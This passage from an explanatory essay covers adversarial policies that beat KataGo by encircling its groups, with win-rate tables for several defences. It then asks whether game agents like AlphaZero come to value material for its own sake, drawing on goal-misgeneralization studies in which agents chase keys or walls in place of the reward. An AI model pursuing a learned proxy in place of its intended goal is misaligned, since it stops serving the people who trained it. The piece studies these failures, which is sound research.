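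None of Wu's comparison runs removes only the reward for points, so the effect of that reward on playing strength is unclear. In his comment on Du's work, Wu suspects that programs are easier to attack when they try hard to gain points, because they more often play elsewhere instead of answering the opponent's last move. This gives an attacker more moves in a row in one area.

### Attacks on large groups

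*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a network trained to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misses several chances to save the ring, and losing so many stones is usually enough to lose it the game. The adversary is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs.

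For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came at move 210, and the adversary captured it at move 217.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games. The website's *Human games* page reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. He captured the ring in the other game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero.

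KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. According to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, early versions of this defence left gaps because the network first learned to judge positions shortly before the capture. It would take several generations of networks to learn to judge earlier positions, where the ring can still be saved.

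Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer, which lets distant points exchange information directly. The table gives results for attacks on a ring, with a different adversary for most of the networks.

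| Network under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | None | 100% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
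| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer, no special training | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round network in 81% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues could still always find an attack that worked, usually by slightly varying the shape of the ring or of the stones inside it. A person would find these variations equally easy to defend against. The newest networks tested were from 2024, so KataGo's current networks may do better. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

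Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't need a ring. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule currently forbids, but the network didn't predict the problem in advance.

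### Does KataGo overvalue the ring or misjudge its safety?

KataGo could misjudge the ring in two ways. It might give a large group of stones the same value even when the group is doomed. Or it might value the stones correctly for a living group but wrongly predict that this group will live.

Wu favours the second explanation. In a discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he suggests that the network counts liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the total from one side and passes the sum on. This works for a line of stones or a branching group. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so five might be counted as ten or fifteen. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training does little to teach the network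 a better method.

When he edited positions to break the ring but leave the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. He was more than 70% confident that the cause was a combination of the convolutional design and the scarcity of rings in training. The later transformer result counts against the convolutional design as a cause, because a network without that limitation made the same kind of error, but scarcity could still explain the errors in both networks.

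Wu thinks the network miscounts eyes in the same way, and KataGo's inputs give some reason to focus on eyes. The input marks the exact number of liberties once a group has three or fewer, so a wrong liberty count can't easily explain why KataGo stays confident until the last moment. A wrong eye count can explain this, because a group with two eyes is safe even with only two liberties. Such a group always has at least two liberties, so the mistake would become obvious when the group is down to one, just before the capture, which is often when KataGo's estimate collapses.

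The timing also makes it unlikely that KataGo gives the stones a fixed value. One move before the capture, the whole ring is still on the board, but KataGo's estimate of its winning chance has already fallen from near certainty to almost nothing. The network can evidently discount stones that are about to be captured, as AlphaZero's seemed to do with a queen under attack, but it detects the coming capture too late.

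A direct test would look for the eye count inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo on rings changed the same channels. If those channels encode too many eyes for the ring, the error is in how the network represents the context. If they encode the right number and the ownership output still predicts that the ring will survive, the network is valuing the stones as safe even though it encodes the information that they are not.

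## Does valuing material count as an instrumental value that has become intrinsic?

A network that gives a high value to bishops that cannot win the game may just have forecast the wrong result. Some AI safety researchers worry about another possibility, that a resource's instrumental value to an agent becomes intrinsic. A resource has instrumental value if it helps the agent achieve something else, and intrinsic value if the agent pursues it for its own sake. Working out how a resource will help takes time, so a trained agent may store a quick estimate of its usefulness. The hypothesis is that the agent may then keep pursuing the resource where it is useless.

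### Where the hypothesis comes from

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a trained program "proxy aligned" if it has learned to optimise a stand-in for its training objective. In one form, side-effect alignment, the program does better on the training objective as a direct result of pursuing the stand-in, at least in situations like those in training. A chess program that collected pieces for their own sake, and won its training games as a result, would be side-effect aligned.

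In the online discussion of the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argued that training AlphaZero on a reward doesn't guarantee that the finished program pursues that reward. It might pursue something that used to go along with the reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. Turner gave no evidence that AlphaZero values captures in themselves.

In the clearest experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a simple video game set in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half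 of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this partly because keys are a more frequent sign of progress than rewards.

### The case for seeing it in chess networks

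The value head can rate a side higher for having an extra rook without finding a plan that uses it. Leela's network looks several moves ahead internally, but the rook may only become useful much later. The network also evaluates positions unlike those in training, such as fortresses and starting positions without bishops, and its estimates there have sometimes been badly wrong.

According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal only if its training is varied enough to produce real skill and some proxy correlates with the reward in training but not in the new situation. Chess networks meet both conditions. The researchers also expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. Material is simpler than winning and gives more frequent feedback, since a program can count pieces at any move but learns the result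 only once per game.

The policy head could also have learned a preference that the value head lacks. Langosco and colleagues found such a difference in a game-playing agent with separate outputs for choosing moves and estimating value. During training, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Its value estimate was high near that end whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall.

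Leela's forgotten sacrifices show a similar split between the two heads, so a preference for keeping pieces could exist in the policy head alone. But the steering experiments gave clearer evidence for safety than for material.

### The case against

Material can affect AlphaZero's search only through the outputs of its two heads. To give pieces a separate value in the search, a programmer would have to make it maximise something like

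v + βm,

where m is the material difference and β is the extra value of a pawn. Wu added a comparable term for points to KataGo's search, but AlphaZero's has none for material.

A preference for material could still be hidden inside v, but Leela's habit of giving pieces away in won games counts against a strong one. In the earlier example, a knight added only 0.007 to v in a won game. If v also included 0.03 for having a knight, regardless of its effect on winning, the knight would add 0.037, more than five times as much. Leela would then have much more reason to keep the knight and could do so without giving anything up.

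Training also works against such a preference, because overrating material increases the value head's training error. The overrating can persist in positions that are rare in training or that the network can't tell apart from others. The fortress results fit this explanation, since training on fortresses removed most of the errors.

Rewards also add up over the course of a game, while forecasts of its result do not. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a simple example in which a slight confusion of means with ends in the reward function leads an agent that optimises it to do very badly by the true goal. A chess version might give a reward of 1 for a win and 0.01 for every move on which a side has an extra queen. Keeping the queen for 100 moves would then earn as much reward as winning, so the agent could earn more by prolonging the game.

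AlphaZero receives no such rewards. Its search counts the forecast once for each line of play, not at every move. If the line reaches the end of the game, only the result counts, so a queen that didn't help to win adds nothing.

The main disagreement in the discussion with Turner was over how far search removes the influence of material. One commenter replied that Monte Carlo tree search approaches perfect play as it grows, so it will learn when a capture is less useful than usual. Turner pointed out that AlphaZero was extremely strong without search, which suggests that much of its skill is in the network. The commenter is right about an unlimited search, but a real search stops long before most lines reach the end of the game. AlphaZero misjudged most of the fortress positions even after a million simulations, so an estimate stored in the network can affect its play even with a very large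 search.

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that a program that was "trying to win" would do more than choose good legal moves. It might look for more games to win or set traps for weaker opponents, and ordinary chess programs do neither. Leela's odds bots do play for human mistakes, but only because their developers changed the search and the training games to encourage this. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, replied to the post that chess programs do pursue goals, and are safe because they can do so few things.

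Researchers can test the hypothesis without settling that dispute. Langosco and colleagues compare two descriptions of an agent's behaviour, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it is a mechanism with no aim. If the first description fits better but the agent does badly on the reward it was trained for, they conclude that it is pursuing the wrong goal, which leaves open whether the agent wants anything.

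### Changing the goal

In most chess positions, a program that values material for its own sake plays much like one that values it as a means of winning, so those positions can't be used to tell the two apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same point about keys and chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent rewarded for both keys and chests usually behaves much like one rewarded only for chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the first agent usually makes long detours for keys it can't use.

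Reversing the goal should separate the two kinds of chess program more clearly. Researchers could retrain a chess network on antichess, where a player wins by losing every piece, and measure how long extra material keeps raising its value output.

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues reversed the goal of Hex by using Misère Hex, in which a player who connects their two edges loses. Hex has no captures, so the closest counterpart to material is a well-connected group of stones, which helps in Hex but is dangerous in Misère Hex.

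The researchers trained AlphaZero-style Hex networks for 20 hours each on boards of five sizes, then had them play Misère Hex on an 11×11 board against a network trained for 20 hours on Misère Hex alone. Both sides searched 800 positions per move, and the Hex networks lost every game. These losses do not show that the networks valued connection for its own sake, because a network's input describes the board but not the goal. Even a network that predicted Hex results perfectly would have kept predicting them while playing Misère Hex.

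The networks then trained for another 20 hours on Misère Hex and played the same opponent again. In a second version, the researchers began this retraining by resetting the final layers before the two heads. The last column shows how networks did when retrained on ordinary 11×11 Hex instead, against an opponent trained only on that game.

| Board used in the first 20 hours | Misère Hex, win rate | Misère Hex with final layers reset | Ordinary 11×11 Hex |
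|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 57% | 87% | 81% |
| 9×9 | 94% | 96% | 73% |
| 11×11 | 98% | 93% | – |
| 13×13 | 57% | 73% | 40% |
| 19×19 | 3% | 1% | 45% |

The 11×11 network won 98% of its games after retraining, so any leftover preference for connection was too weak to do much harm. It had trained for twice as long as its opponent, but spent half of that time on the opposite goal. Some of what it learned about Hex must have remained useful. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) similarly says that policies and value functions transfer badly between these two games, but that the features inside the network can still help.

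The 19×19 network was the exception, doing far worse than a network with no earlier training. It was nearly competitive after retraining on ordinary 11×11 Hex, so the change of board alone doesn't explain its failure. An old preference for connection could have held it back, but resetting the final layers didn't help, so the problem was probably not confined to those layers. Each training setup also seems to have produced only one network, and another run might have turned out differently.

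Soemers and colleagues measured wins but did not track how the value of any feature changed during retraining. A later paper, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2023), extends the approach to any pair of games in a library of more than 1,000. Researchers could use the same approach for chess variants and run a piece-count regression at regular intervals during retraining to track how the value of material changes.

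The time that the old material weight lasts would not be enough to decide the question. Suppose that a pawn adds 0.2 to the raw score in chess and should take away 0.1 in antichess. If the gap closes exponentially, the pawn's weight after t training steps is

w(t) = −0.1 + 0.3e^(−t/T),

where T sets the speed of learning. If T is 10,000 steps, an extra pawn continues to raise the raw score for about 11,000 steps. A network that only forecasts results would show this delay too, because it has to unlearn its old estimate.

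Researchers would therefore need to compare material with other features that had similar weights and also needed to change. Material would stand out if its weight took much longer to adjust than theirs, or settled above the level that the new results support. Mobility would be harder to interpret, because having more moves may still help in antichess.

Another test could check whether a network gives up a better result to keep a piece that it can't use. Researchers could collect one set of positions where the only winning move gives up a useless piece, and another where the only winning move is equally hard to find but loses no material. They could then record the policy head's move and the value head's rating of the position after each option. If the network only made forecasting errors, it should fail about equally often on both sets. A preference for material would lead to more failures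 on the first set, especially where the value head rates giving up the piece higher.

### How far the results apply to other agents

AlphaZero was trained for a single goal, so its training never required it to separate material from winning. An agent with many goals might learn when a resource is useful. But if the resource helped with almost all of its goals, the agent might also learn to collect it whatever the goal was.

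AlphaZero also gets an exact result for each game. Langosco and colleagues' agents had exact rewards too and still learned the wrong goal, so exact feedback alone doesn't prevent the problem. Variety in training also matters. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin.

Other agents learn their rewards from people's judgements. Marklund and colleagues warn that such rewards can mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. A chess program trained on people's ratings of positions could have this problem, because players tend to rate a position with an extra rook highly even when the rook can't affect the result.

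Overvaluing material is risky against an opponent, since a program that takes every piece on offer will fall into traps. In the maze, an agent that collects an unnecessary key loses only time. However, in self-play the opponent is a copy of the same program, so it may fail to exploit an error that both sides make. KataGo, for example, still had trouble with rings of stones after millions of games against itself.

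Search can also correct AlphaZero's estimates during a game. The maze agent chose each move from its network without search, so a mistaken preference for keys directly affected its behaviour. A chess program is also limited to legal moves, so it can't seek queens outside the game, however highly it values them.
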